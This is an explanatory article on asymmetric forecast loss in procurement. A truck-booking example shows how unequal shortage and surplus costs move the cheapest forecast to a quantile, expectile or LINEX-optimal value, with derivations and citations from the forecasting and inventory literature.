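# Asymmetric forecast loss in resource procurement: how unequal costs of under- and over-forecasting change the best forecast

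## Why does ordering too little cost a different amount from ordering too much?

Forecast loss is asymmetric when a forecast that is too low costs a different amount from one that is too high by the same margin. This matters to any organisation that must commit to a resource before it knows how much it will need, such as a haulier booking trucks, a hospital writing next month's rota, or a utility buying tomorrow's power. An organisation that orders too little covers the gap at last-minute prices or turns work away, while one that orders too much returns the excess, resells it, or pays for it to stand idle, and these costs need not be equal and seldom are.

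Versions of this problem date back to at least 1888, when Francis Edgeworth asked how much cash a bank should hold against unpredictable withdrawals. The modern treatment goes back to a 1951 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak, and is now usually called the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must decide each morning how many papers to stock and cannot sell the leftovers the next day. The seller knows what each missing copy and each leftover copy costs, but not how many copies customers will want.

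### Forecasts and bookings

Demand is the quantity that the work turns out to require, whether or not anyone booked it. The most complete forecast of demand is a predictive distribution, which gives the forecaster's probability for every possible value. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a planner thinks that next Tuesday's loads will need 80 trucks with probability 10%, 90 with 20%, 100 with 40%, 110 with 20% and 120 with 10%. A point forecast is a single number reported in place of this distribution. The obvious choice is the mean, the average of the values weighted by their probabilities, which here is 100. The planner has under-forecast if demand exceeds the reported number and over-forecast if demand is below it.

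Many organisations work only with a point forecast, according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an open textbook on demand forecasting by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen. That makes it easy to treat "we expect 100" as "book 100". In *Choice under uncertainty*, a later chapter, a firm expects to sell 100,000 units, sets its sales staff a target of 110,000 to motivate them, and orders 120,000 from its manufacturer in case demand runs high. All three numbers can be sensible at once, because only the 100,000 is a forecast. In another chapter, *A simple example*, the point forecast for a perishable product is 2,752 units a week, but a manager who wants an 85% chance of meeting all demand orders 3,260. The extra 508 units reflect the spread of the predictive distribution and the manager's dislike of running out, not greater optimism about sales.

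A loss function gives the cost of each combination of forecast and outcome, so it determines how much a manager should worry about running out. In *A graphical analysis of cost-sensitive regression problems*, Hernández-Orallo (2012) calls a loss function symmetric if forecasting too high by some amount always costs the same as forecasting too low by that amount. He adds that real problems rarely have symmetric costs, and his examples include sales, calls and demand.

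### Turning prices into costs: a firm that books trucks

Suppose a firm books trucks a week ahead at 500 each. If it needs more, it hires the extra trucks at the last minute for 800 each. If it needs fewer, it cancels the spare ones and gets 400 back for each. Assume for now that last-minute trucks are always available and that prices don't depend on the number of trucks.

Write $D$ for the number of trucks the firm needs and $Q$ for the number it books. When the booking is too small, the firm pays 500 for every truck it booked and 800 for every truck it still lacks. Since 800 is 500 plus 300, the bill rearranges:

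$$500Q + 800(D - Q) = 500D + 300(D - Q).$$

When the booking is too large, the firm pays 500 for every truck booked and recovers 400 on each spare one:

$$500Q - 400(Q - D) = 500D + 100(Q - D).$$

The total cost is therefore 500 for each truck needed, plus 300 for each truck short or 100 for each truck spare. If the firm needs 100 trucks and has booked 90, it pays 45,000 in advance and 8,000 on the day, for a total of 53,000, which is 50,000 plus ten times 300. If it has booked 110, it pays 55,000 in advance and gets 4,000 back, for a net cost of 51,000, which is 50,000 plus ten times 100.

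The firm would spend 500 times demand even with perfect foresight, so that amount drops out when we compare forecasts. The underage cost, $c_u$, is the extra cost of each unit of demand not booked in advance, here 300. The overage cost, $c_o$, is the cost of each unit booked in advance and not needed, after any refund or resale, here 100. Notation varies between papers. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) uses $c_u$ and $c_o$, while *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses $b$ for the shortage cost and $h$ for the holding cost.

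People often mistakenly take the costs of shortage and surplus straight from the price list, as 800 for a truck we lacked and 500 for a truck we did not need. This makes a shortage look 1.6 times as bad as a surplus, when the true ratio is three to one. Lecture slides from Seoul National University avoid this mistake by measuring the cost of each error against the order you would have placed had you known demand. In their example, a suit costs the retailer 110 and sells for 90 in the end-of-season sale, so ordering one too many costs 20 rather than 110.

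The planner can use these two costs and the predictive distribution to calculate the expected extra cost of a booking. If the firm books 100 trucks, the mean of the distribution, it has a 30% chance of having too few and a 30% chance of having too many, and the possible errors are the same size in both directions. However, the expected extra cost is 1,200 from shortages and 400 from surpluses.

### Other ways to cover a gap, other fates for a surplus

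The costs of ordering too few and too many are easy to calculate for trucks with a spot price and a refund, because an invoice exists for both errors. In other cases, somebody has to work out which prices to use. Either way, the cost of an error is what the organisation paid minus what it would have paid had it known how much it needed.

| What happens | Prices that enter the cost per unit |
|---|---|
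| **Shortfall** ($c_u$) | |
| Spot hire | last-minute price minus advance price |
| Overtime | overtime rate minus ordinary rate |
| Agency staff | agency's charge minus the cost of the same hour from the organisation's own staff |
| Subcontractor | subcontractor's price minus the cost of doing the job in-house |
| Lost sale | selling price minus unit cost, plus any later business that goes with it |
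| **Surplus** ($c_o$) | |
| Refund | advance price minus refund |
| Resale | purchase price minus resale price |
| Idle time | the full wage or hire charge, minus the value of any other work done |
| Waste | purchase price plus disposal |

*Choice under uncertainty* gives the example of a baker whose bagels cost 10 cents to make and sell for $1.50. The baker gives unsold bagels to a kitchen for the homeless, so each bagel too many costs 10 cents. Each bagel too few costs $1.40 in lost margin, which is fourteen times as much but doesn't appear on any invoice.

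A surplus can cost more than a shortage, although high margins and expensive last-minute hire can make the shortage the worse error. Suppose a warehouse pays 20 an hour, covers shortfalls with overtime at 30, and cannot send people home when work runs out. An hour short costs an extra 10 ($c_u$), since the firm would have paid 20 for it anyway, while an idle hour costs the full 20 ($c_o$). The manager therefore does better to roster slightly too few people and pay for some overtime. *Node-Level Financial Optimization in Demand Forecasting Through Dynamic Cost Asymmetry and Feedback* (Casadei, Grupp and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case at Amazon's German delivery stations near the Swiss border, where high wages make overstaffing expensive and so favour erring low.

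The costs can also change. A cancellation clause in next year's haulage contract could cut the refund from 400 to zero. This would raise $c_o$ from 100 to 500 and make ordering too much the more expensive error, even if demand and how well it can be predicted stayed the same.

### Why forecasters still aim at the mean

Most forecasters do not routinely build these two costs into their work. The standard target in research is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and demand. Squaring removes the sign, so a forecast that is ten trucks too low or too high counts as 100 either way.

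For a given predictive distribution, the expected squared error of a forecast equals the variance of demand plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. The forecaster can't change the variance, so reporting the mean minimizes the expected squared error. In the truck example the variance is 120. The table shows the expected squared error and expected extra cost for three numbers, each used as both the forecast and the booking. The extra cost is 300 per truck short and 100 per truck spare.

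| Trucks forecast and booked | Expected squared error | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 220 | 3,400 |
| 100 | 120 | 1,600 |
| 110 | 220 | 1,400 |

Forecasts of 90 and 110 have the same squared error, and 100 has a lower one. But 90 costs the firm far more money than the other two, and 110 costs the least. How far above the mean the firm should order depends on the critical ratio, $c_u / (c_u + c_o)$, where $c_u$ and $c_o$ are the costs per unit of ordering too little and too much. Here the ratio is 0.75.

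Squared error is more common in forecasting research than in business. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, reviewed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and found squared error in 21 of the 32 forecasting papers in the *International Journal of Forecasting* and in 58 of 63 in *Monthly Weather Review*. In four business surveys he collected, the share of respondents using squared error was 27% in 1982 and no more than 10% in the three later ones, where absolute percentage error was the most common measure at 44% to 52%. But absolute percentage error does not help much when ordering too little and ordering too much have different costs, because for any given level of demand it is also the same size whether the forecast was ten trucks too high or ten too low.

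Some researchers set the order equal to the point forecast. *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (2023) criticises earlier work for ignoring unequal costs by ordering the mean forecast. The inventory simulator in *Beyond Accuracy* also orders the point forecast, even though it has separate costs for shortage and surplus.

The symmetric target survives partly because it is convenient. Squared error is smooth and has a single lowest point, which makes it easy to minimise by computer, and Sharma, Estella Aguerri and Guimarans (2025), in *Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation on Networks*, give this as a reason for its dominance. Another reason is probably more important. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, suggest that asymmetric loss functions are rare in practice because it is hard to put figures on the losses, or even to name the decision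 that a forecast will serve. A national weather forecast has thousands of users, whose costs differ. A sales forecast that goes to purchasing, finance and the warehouse has the same problem on a smaller scale.

The cost of ordering too little is harder to estimate than the cost of ordering too much. When an item is out of stock, a customer may buy a substitute, perhaps one with a higher margin, or may wait, or may leave and never come back. *Choice under uncertainty* cites research on a mail-order catalogue in which the indirect costs of a stockout, from other items not bought and lost future business, were almost twice the revenue lost on the missing item. A retailer that included only the immediate margin in $c_u$ would have badly underestimated it. Hernández-Orallo adds that the asymmetry can change from week to week or day to day, for instance as a warehouse fills up, so a model trained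 for one fixed ratio of costs may soon be unsuitable.

These seem good reasons for a forecaster to report the mean, or better still the whole predictive distribution, but not for a planner to book the mean when a contract sets the prices, as the truck firm's does. How forecasts are judged matters even before anyone places an order. Van Calster, Van den Bossche and colleagues (2020), in *Profit-oriented sales forecasting*, compared forecasting methods on 35 monthly sales series, 20 of them from Coca-Cola, and found that judging by expected profit instead of accuracy could change which method ranked best.

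### When the forecasts have to add up

So far the firm has had one number to forecast, but most firms have many, and the numbers form a hierarchy, a set of series in which some are sums of others. For example, the trucks needed at each depot add up to the trucks needed in the region, and the regions add up to the national total. Past demand always adds up this way, but forecasts made separately for each series, called base forecasts, may not. A firm might forecast 100 trucks for one depot, 60 for the other and 150 for the region that contains only those two. Forecasts that add up correctly are coherent, and adjusting base forecasts to make them coherent is called reconciliation. The chapter *Forecasting hierarchies* describes the simplest remedies, which are to forecast the depots and add them up, or to forecast the total and divide it among the depots. Unequal costs complicate both, because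 a depot and a head office that buy on different terms can face different values of $c_u$ and $c_o$ for the same truck.

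## Which single number is the cheapest forecast when cost is proportional to the error?

If a single depot incurs a constant extra cost per truck short and a constant extra cost per spare truck, the solution to the newsvendor problem gives an exact formula for the cheapest booking. The formula depends only on the critical ratio and the predictive distribution.

### One more truck

Suppose the firm has booked $Q$ trucks and is considering one more. If demand exceeds $Q$, the extra truck saves the last-minute premium of 300. Otherwise it costs 100 after the refund. If $P$ is the probability that demand exceeds $Q$, the expected saving is $300P$ and the expected cost is $100(1-P)$. The saving is larger when $P$ is above 25%, so the firm should keep adding trucks until it has a 75% chance of having enough.

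In the five-value distribution, demand exceeds 100 trucks with probability 30%, so each truck from the 101st to the 110th saves 90 and costs 70 on average. Demand exceeds 110 with probability only 10%, so the 111th truck saves 30 and costs 90 on average. The firm should book 110 trucks, the number with the lowest expected cost.

The same argument works for any pair of costs. The firm should stop adding to its booking when the probability of having enough reaches $c_u/(c_u+c_o)$, the critical ratio. A quantile is the value that demand stays at or below with a given probability, so the cheapest booking is the quantile at the critical ratio. If the two costs are equal, this is the median, which demand exceeds half the time. Raising both costs tenfold makes errors ten times as expensive but doesn't change the best booking.

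When demand comes in whole units or lumps, there may be no booking whose probability of covering demand exactly equals the ratio. The best booking is then the smallest one whose probability is at least the ratio. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a shop that buys Christmas ornaments at 55, sells them at 80 and clears the leftovers at 40. Each ornament too many costs 15 and each ornament too few costs 25, so the ratio is 25/(25 + 15) = 0.625. Demand is at most six with probability 45% and at most seven with probability 75%, so the shop should order seven.

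### The same answer by calculus

Charging 300 for each truck short and 100 for each truck spare is an example of pinball loss, which is proportional to the size of the error but has a different slope on each side. Let $f$ be the density of demand and $F(Q)$ the probability that demand is at most $Q$. The expected cost of errors is

$$C(Q) = c_u\int_Q^{\infty}(x-Q)f(x)\,dx + c_o\int_{-\infty}^{Q}(Q-x)f(x)\,dx.$$

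Raising $Q$ slightly reduces the shortfall wherever demand is above $Q$ and increases the surplus wherever it is below, so

$$C'(Q) = -c_u\,(1-F(Q)) + c_o\,F(Q).$$

Setting this to zero gives

$$F(Q^*) = \frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}.$$

The second derivative is $(c_u+c_o)f(Q)$, which is never negative, so the cost curve is bowl-shaped and its minimum is where it is level. Khanra and Soman (2013), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Newsboy Model*, prove the same result without the second derivative, so their proof also covers densities that jump.

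Edgeworth's *The mathematical theory of banking*, which he read to the British Association in September 1886, describes a bank facing the same trade-off. A short account by the events company Corinium explains that the bank could hold cash or invest it, and lost money if withdrawals forced it to sell an investment early. Holding too much cash meant losing interest. Airlines and hotels call the formula Littlewood's rule and use it to decide how many seats or rooms to hold back for late customers who pay more.

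### Normal demand

The five-value distribution kept the arithmetic short, but a planner is more likely to have a smooth curve. Suppose instead that demand is normal with a mean of 100 trucks and a standard deviation of 20, which makes it more uncertain than before. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative probability and $\varphi$ the density of the standard normal distribution. The cheapest booking is

$$Q^* = \mu + z^*\sigma, \qquad z^* = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}\right),$$

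where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A ratio of 0.75 gives $z^* = 0.674$ and a booking of about 113.5 trucks.

To find out what this booking costs, note that shortfall minus surplus always equals $D - Q$. The expected shortfall is therefore $\mu - Q$ plus the expected surplus, and the cost becomes

$$C(Q) = c_u(\mu-Q) + (c_u+c_o)\,E[\max(Q-D,0)].$$

For normal demand the expected surplus is $\sigma\,[z\Phi(z)+\varphi(z)]$, where $z=(Q-\mu)/\sigma$, so

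$$C(Q) = \sigma\left\{(c_u+c_o)\,[\varphi(z)+z\Phi(z)] - c_u z\right\}.$$

At the cheapest booking $\Phi(z^*)$ equals the critical ratio, so $(c_u+c_o)z^*\Phi(z^*)$ equals $c_u z^*$ and the two terms cancel. What remains is the minimum cost:

$$C(Q^*) = (c_u+c_o)\,\sigma\,\varphi(z^*).$$

For the truck firm this is 400 × 20 × 0.318, or about 2,540. Booking the mean makes $z$ zero, where the normal density is 0.399, and raises the cost to about 3,190. Moving the booking from 100 to 113.5 therefore saves 650, a fifth of the cost of errors. The firm could save about as much by booking the mean and cutting the standard deviation from 20 to 16, so better forecasting and better use of the forecast are both worth paying for.

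The minimum cost does not depend on the mean. A depot that needs 1,000 trucks with a standard deviation of 20 loses as much to errors as one that needs 100 with the same standard deviation. The minimum cost and the distance between the cheapest booking and the mean are both proportional to the standard deviation, so greater uncertainty moves the booking further in whichever direction the costs favour. If the smaller depot's standard deviation doubles to 40, its cheapest booking rises to 127 and costs 5,080, because the firm has to book further above the mean to leave only a 25% chance of running short. If the costs were reversed, so that a spare truck cost three times as much as a missing one, the cheapest booking would be 86.5 for a standard deviation of 20 and 73 for 40.

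This does not depend on the normal curve. Gerchak and Mossman (1992), in *On the Effect of Demand Randomness on Inventories and Costs*, considered moving every possible value of demand away from the mean in the same proportion. If each value moves twice as far from the mean, the best order also moves twice as far from it, and its expected cost doubles.

A higher variance does not by itself raise the cost, though. Khanra and Soman mention a published counterexample by Ridder, van der Laan and Salomon, and a simple one is easy to construct. Suppose demand is 98 trucks with probability 98% and 198 with probability 2%. The mean is still 100, and the variance is 196, compared with 120 for the five-value distribution. Yet a firm that books 98 trucks loses only 600 on average, because it almost always books exactly the right number, while the best booking for the five-value distribution loses 1,400.

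### What a wrong ratio costs

Firms seldom know their two costs exactly, so it matters how much they lose by aiming at the wrong probability. The table uses the same true costs, 300 and 100, and the same normally distributed demand as above.

| Probability aimed at | Implied cost of a truck short, relative to a truck spare | Booking | Expected error cost | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
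| 0.50 | 1 | 100.0 | 3,190 | 26% |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 105.1 | 2,790 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 113.5 | 2,540 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 125.6 | 2,940 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 132.9 | 3,460 | 36% |

A planner who uses a target of 0.90 behaves as if a missing truck cost nine times as much as a spare one. That is three times the true ratio, but it raises the cost of errors by only 16%. Taking the costs straight from the price list, as 800 and 500, gives a target of 0.62 and a booking of 106, which costs about 8% more than necessary. Rough cost estimates are usually much better than none, but setting the target too high can be as bad as ignoring the asymmetry. At these prices, demanding 95% cover leads to higher error costs than booking the mean.

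Small booking errors add little to the expected cost because the cost curve is flat at its minimum. For normal demand, the fractional increase in cost near the minimum is roughly half the square of the booking error, measured in standard deviations. An error of ten trucks is half a standard deviation here, so it should add about 12.5%. The exact figures are 11% for booking ten too many and 14% for booking ten too few.

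Khanra and Soman found a less reassuring result for normal demand with a standard deviation of a quarter of the mean and a critical ratio of 0.75. Ordering 5% too much or too little added less than 3% to the cost, and a 10% error added 10% to 12%. But a 20% error added 34% when the order was too large and 50% when it was too small. They conclude that the newsvendor problem is much more sensitive to such errors than the economic order quantity, a standard formula for the size of each reorder when demand is steady and known. There, a 20% error adds at most 2.5%.

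Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the scale used to measure the error. Cost depends on how large the error is relative to the spread of demand, and in their example 20% of the order is almost one standard deviation. A depot with a mean demand of 1,000 trucks and a standard deviation of 20 would be worse off, since an order 5% too high would be wrong by about two and a half standard deviations. Khanra and Soman do find that the penalty for a given percentage error grows as demand becomes steadier relative to its mean.

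They also tried 10% errors in the mean, the standard deviation and both costs, in every combination of too high and too low. The error in the mean always affected the order most. At a ratio of 0.75, 10% errors in the two costs in opposite directions changed the ratio by only about 5%. A firm in this position probably gains more from a good demand forecast than from working out whether the premium is 300 or 330.

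If demand is symmetric with a single peak and the planner is unsure of the best order, it is better to err high when the ratio is above one half and low when it is below. Demand values further from the mean are less likely, so the cost rises more slowly in that direction. *Sensitivity analysis of the newsvendor model* (Khanra, Soman and Bandyopadhyay, 2014) cites experiments by Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) in which managers tended to do the opposite, ordering too little when the ratio was high and too much when it was low. Others have confirmed this tendency, called the pull-to-centre effect.

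### When the cheapest forecast is below the mean

The cheapest booking is above the mean only if the critical ratio exceeds $F(\mu)$, the probability that demand is at or below its mean. For normal demand, the mean is also the median, so $F(\mu) = 1/2$ and a firm should book more than the mean whenever shortages are the more expensive error. If $F(\mu)$ is greater than 1/2, the cheapest booking can be below the mean even when shortages are more expensive.

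Suppose the depot mostly has quiet days, with an occasional very large job, so that demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100. The probability that demand exceeds $x$ is then $e^{-x/100}$. Demand is at or below its mean on 63% of days, because a few huge days pull the mean up. Suppose also that the last-minute price falls from 800 to 650, so that a missing truck costs an extra 150 and a spare one still costs 100. The critical ratio is 0.6, and the cheapest booking is

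$$Q^* = -100\ln(1-0.6) \approx 91.6.$$

Although shortages cost 1.5 times as much as surpluses, the firm should book eight trucks fewer than the mean. At the original ratio of 0.75, it would book 139 trucks, well above the mean.

In this case, booking the mean would cost the firm about 9,200 in errors, only slightly more than the minimum of 9,160. A planner who wrongly assumed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, both 100, would book 125 and lose about 9,670. That distribution also gives a 16% chance of negative demand, which should have warned the planner that it was a poor fit. Gallego, Katircioglu and Ramachandran (2003), in *A Note on The Inventory Management of High Risk Items*, warn that treating highly variable demand as normal can badly overstate or understate the right stock level.

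The shape of the demand distribution may matter less over several periods. *Multi-period Newsvendor Model* (2026) extends the problem to that case, and its model is "quite tolerant" of differences between the assumed and true distributions. This is somewhat reassuring for products with steady demand, but it seems unwise to rely on it for a depot with a few enormous jobs.

### Why the best forecast is biased

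With a normal distribution and a ratio of 0.75, the cheapest forecast is 13.5 trucks above the mean. Over many days, it exceeds demand by 13.5 trucks on average and is too high on three days out of four. Forecasters usually regard bias, an average error that differs from zero, as a fault to correct, but correcting it here would add 650 a day to the firm's costs.

Economists worked this out for forecasts in general. Granger (1969), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, argued that costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and are often asymmetric. He suggested adding a constant to the usual forecast, an approach he described as useful but not optimal. He showed that under fairly general conditions the constant is zero if costs are symmetric, and gave a simple expression for it when costs are linear with unequal slopes.

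Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, pointed out that Granger's result assumed normal errors with a constant variance, whereas the variance in economic and financial data often changes over time. They showed that the best forecast under normal errors is the mean plus an adjustment that depends on the loss function and the current variance. For pinball loss the adjustment is $z^*\sigma$, so it should be larger in more uncertain weeks. They also noted that with pinball loss one can draw the cumulative distribution, whatever its shape, and read off the value at the critical ratio.

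They compared the best forecast with two others, the mean and the mean plus a constant chosen for the average variance. The table applies their comparison to the truck firm, whose mean demand is always 100. The constant is 13.5 trucks, the best amount to add when the standard deviation is 20.

| Standard deviation that week | Cheapest booking | Its expected error cost | Cost of always booking 113.5 | Cost of booking the mean |
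|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 103.4 | 640 | 1,350 | 800 |
| 20 | 113.5 | 2,540 | 2,540 | 3,190 |
| 40 | 127.0 | 5,080 | 5,390 | 6,380 |

In the quiet week, the constant adjustment is worse than none because the firm pays for about ten trucks to guard against a surge that the forecaster has good reason not to expect. Christoffersen and Diebold found more generally that the plain mean beats a fixed correction when volatility is low enough. A rule such as "add 13.5 trucks" or "add 13.5%" therefore works well only if next week is about as uncertain as the average week. To set the margin properly, the planner needs to forecast the uncertainty as well as the mean, even when the output is a single number.

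### Exactly which losses make a quantile the best forecast

So far, the cost of an error has depended only on how many trucks the forecast was out by. The class of losses for which a quantile is best is wider than that. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, describes it exactly. Let $x$ be the forecast, $y$ the outcome and $\alpha$ a probability between 0 and 1. A loss is generalised piecewise linear if, for some function $g$ that never decreases,

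$$L(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha\,(g(y)-g(x)) & \text{if } x\le y,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(g(x)-g(y)) & \text{if } x\ge y.\end{cases}$$

With $g(y)=y$ this is pinball loss, and $\alpha$ is the critical ratio. The truck firm's costs of 300 and 100 give a loss that is 400 times pinball loss with $\alpha=0.75$, and multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change which forecast is best.

Gneiting's talk *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors* uses a wind farm to explain what $g$ is for. The forecaster predicts wind speed, but the operator sells electricity, and output rises with the cube of the wind speed until the turbines reach their limit. The operator has to sell surplus energy at a loss if the wind is stronger than forecast, and buy the missing energy on the spot market if it is weaker. The cost is proportional to the error in energy, so $g$ converts wind speed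 into energy.

The best forecast of wind speed is still the quantile at the critical ratio, because a quantile remains the same quantile after any conversion that preserves order. If there is a 75% chance that the wind stays at or below some speed, there is at least a 75% chance that output stays at or below its level at that speed. The mean lacks this property. Suppose a truck holds 400 parcels and a depot expects either 300 or 500 parcels, with equal probability. The mean is 400 parcels, which fit in one truck, but the mean number of trucks needed is 1.5.

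Conversely, if the quantile at level $\alpha$ is the best forecast for every predictive distribution, then the loss must have the form above, provided that it is zero for a perfect forecast, never negative, and meets some mild smoothness conditions. This requires the quantile to be best for every distribution, because for any single one many other losses could lead to the same number. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* credits this characterisation to Thomson in 1979 and Saerens in 2000, and cites Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book for the older result that the best forecast under pinball loss is a quantile. That older result makes pinball loss a consistent scoring function for quantiles, meaning that a forecaster asked for the 0.75 quantile gets the best expected score by reporting it honestly.

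A standing instruction to book the 0.75 quantile is right for every depot and every week only if being one unit short always costs three times as much as having one unit spare. The units can be trucks or any quantity that rises with the number of trucks. If the cost instead depends on the squared error, with shortages and surpluses weighted unequally, the best forecast is an expectile.

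## What if cost is not proportional to the error?

A firm that needs two extra trucks at short notice can probably get both at the usual last-minute price. If it needs forty, it may have to bring some from another region and pay more for the fortieth than for the first. The simplest way to make the cost grow faster than the error is to square the error, while still weighting shortages and surpluses unequally. The forecast that minimises this expected loss is called the expectile. Powell and Newey (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, used this loss in regression and found that the results behave much like quantile estimates and are much simpler to calculate.

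### Squared errors with unequal weights

Let $\tau$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on shortages. If the firm needs $D$ trucks and books $Q$, the asymmetric squared loss is

$$L(Q,D) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(D-Q)^2 & \text{if } D > Q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(Q-D)^2 & \text{if } D \le Q.\end{cases}$$

The slope of a squared error is proportional to the error itself, so the expected loss is lowest where

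$$\tau\,E[\max(D-Q,0)] = (1-\tau)\,E[\max(Q-D,0)].$$

The weighted expected shortfall then equals the weighted expected surplus. Gneiting notes that exactly one value satisfies this condition whenever demand has a finite mean. At $\tau = 0.5$ that value is the mean.

Setting $\tau = 0.75$ weights shortages three times as heavily as surpluses. In the five-value distribution (80 to 120 trucks), a booking of 105 leaves an expected surplus of 7.5 trucks, three times the expected shortfall of 2.5, so 105 is the 0.75-expectile. For normal demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the expectile is about 108.7, where the expected surplus is 13.1 trucks and the expected shortfall is 4.4. The 0.75-quantile, 113.5, is too high under this weighted squared loss because its expected surplus of 16.5 trucks is more than five times its expected shortfall of 3.0.

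The quantile and the expectile also respond differently to extreme days. Suppose the busiest day in the five-value distribution needs 160 trucks instead of 120, still with probability 10%. The 0.75-quantile remains 110, but the 0.75-expectile rises from 105 to 113.3. With a constant premium, one more booked truck saves the same amount whether the firm is short by one truck or by fifty, so only the frequency of shortages matters. With squared loss, cutting a shortage from 50 trucks to 49 saves far more than cutting it from one to none, so the size of the shortage matters too. Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, adds that changing the tails of a distribution will generally move its expectiles, whereas a quantile moves only if the distribution changes at the quantile itself.

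It is still possible to convert one into the other. Jones (1994), in *Expectiles and M-quantiles are quantiles*, showed that the expectiles of a distribution are the ordinary quantiles of a second distribution, related to the first by an explicit formula. Rearranging the balance condition gives that second distribution:

$$G(x) = \frac{E[\max(x-D,0)]}{E[\max(x-D,0)] + E[\max(D-x,0)]}.$$

This is the share of the expected error that is surplus. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases, and the $\tau$-expectile is the value of $x$ at which it equals $\tau$. For the normal depot, the cheapest booking of 113.5 is both the 0.75-quantile and the 0.847-expectile.

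However, the conversion depends on the shape of demand. If demand is normal, the 0.75-expectile covers it on 67% of days. For the depot with exponential demand and a mean of 100, the 0.75-expectile is 146 trucks, which covers demand on 77% of days and is higher than the 0.75-quantile of 139. Janczura (2024), in *Expectile regression averaging method for probabilistic forecasting of electricity prices*, gives formulas for converting in both directions and notes that they usually need numerical approximation.

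### A family that contains both

Pinball loss and asymmetric squared loss differ only in the power to which they raise the error. Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera (2018), in *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals*, use a flexible family that Elliott and colleagues published in 2005. Apart from a constant factor, it is

$$L(Q,D) = \begin{cases}\alpha\,|D-Q|^p & \text{if } D > Q,\\ (1-\alpha)\,|D-Q|^p & \text{if } D \le Q.\end{cases}$$

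Here $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of shortages and $p$ determines how fast cost grows with the error. The best forecast is a quantile at $p = 1$ and an expectile at $p = 2$. *The kth power expectile regression* fits regressions with this loss for general $p$.

Ghosh, Sahare and Mukhoti (2020), in *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand*, apply power losses to ordering. Their example is a chemotherapy drug: a shortage interrupts a patient's treatment cycle, and careless disposal of a surplus can harm the environment, so both errors may cost more than the quantity suggests. The best order satisfies

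$$\alpha\,E[\max(D-Q,0)^{p-1}] = (1-\alpha)\,E[\max(Q-D,0)^{p-1}],$$

for $p$ greater than 1. They solve this for two demand distributions. The table applies their results to two depots. At one, every value of demand from 0 to 200 trucks is equally likely, and shortages weigh three times as much as surpluses. At the other, demand is exponential with a mean of 100, and both errors weigh the same.

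| Power $p$ | Best booking, uniform demand, 3:1 weights | Best booking, exponential demand, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 69 |
| 2 | 127 | 100 |
| 3 | 118 | 130 |
| 4 | 114 | 160 |
| 10 | 105 | 334 |

As the power rises, the largest possible errors dominate the expected cost. With uniform demand, the booking moves towards 100, the midpoint of the range, and the three-to-one weighting almost stops mattering. Exponential demand has no upper limit, so the booking keeps rising even with equal weights on the two errors. A high power therefore makes the booking depend heavily on the forecaster's estimates for very rare days, which are usually the least reliable part of the predictive distribution.

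Costs can also accelerate at first and then grow at a steady rate. Last-minute prices might climb as local hauliers run out of trucks, then level off once the firm turns to a national supplier with a fixed rate. Taggart studies a loss like this, quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology uses a symmetric version to score temperature forecasts, because it judged that being wrong by 9°C harms its reputation little more than being wrong by 8°C. The best forecast satisfies the expectile's balance condition, except that errors larger than a cap count as equal to the cap. With a weight of 0.75 and a cap of 20 trucks on both sides, the normal depot should book about 110.1 trucks, between the expectile and the quantile.

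### LINEX loss

In the flexible family, a shortage always costs the same multiple of a surplus of equal size. Linear-exponential loss, or LINEX, lets that multiple grow with the error. Hal Varian introduced it in 1975 for real estate assessment, and Arnold Zellner derived optimal predictors for it in 1986. With $e = D - Q$, it is

$$L(e) = b\,(e^{ae} - ae - 1), \qquad a \neq 0,\ b > 0.$$

If $a$ is positive, the cost of a shortage grows exponentially, while the cost of a large surplus grows almost in proportion to its size. For $a = 0.05$, being 20 trucks short costs about twice as much as having 20 spare, and being 60 short costs almost eight times as much as having 60 spare. Very small errors cost nearly the same in both directions.

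The best booking follows from the expected loss,

$$E[L] = b\left\{e^{-aQ}E[e^{aD}] - a(\mu - Q) - 1\right\},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of demand. Differentiating with respect to $Q$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$Q^* = \frac{1}{a}\ln E[e^{aD}].$$

For normal demand with variance $\sigma^2$, $E[e^{aD}]$ equals $e^{a\mu + a^2\sigma^2/2}$, so

$$Q^* = \mu + \frac{a\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Under LINEX loss, the safety margin is half the asymmetry parameter times the variance. With $a = 0.05$ and a standard deviation of 20 trucks, the margin is 10 trucks. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the margin to 40 trucks, whereas under pinball or asymmetric squared loss the margin would double.

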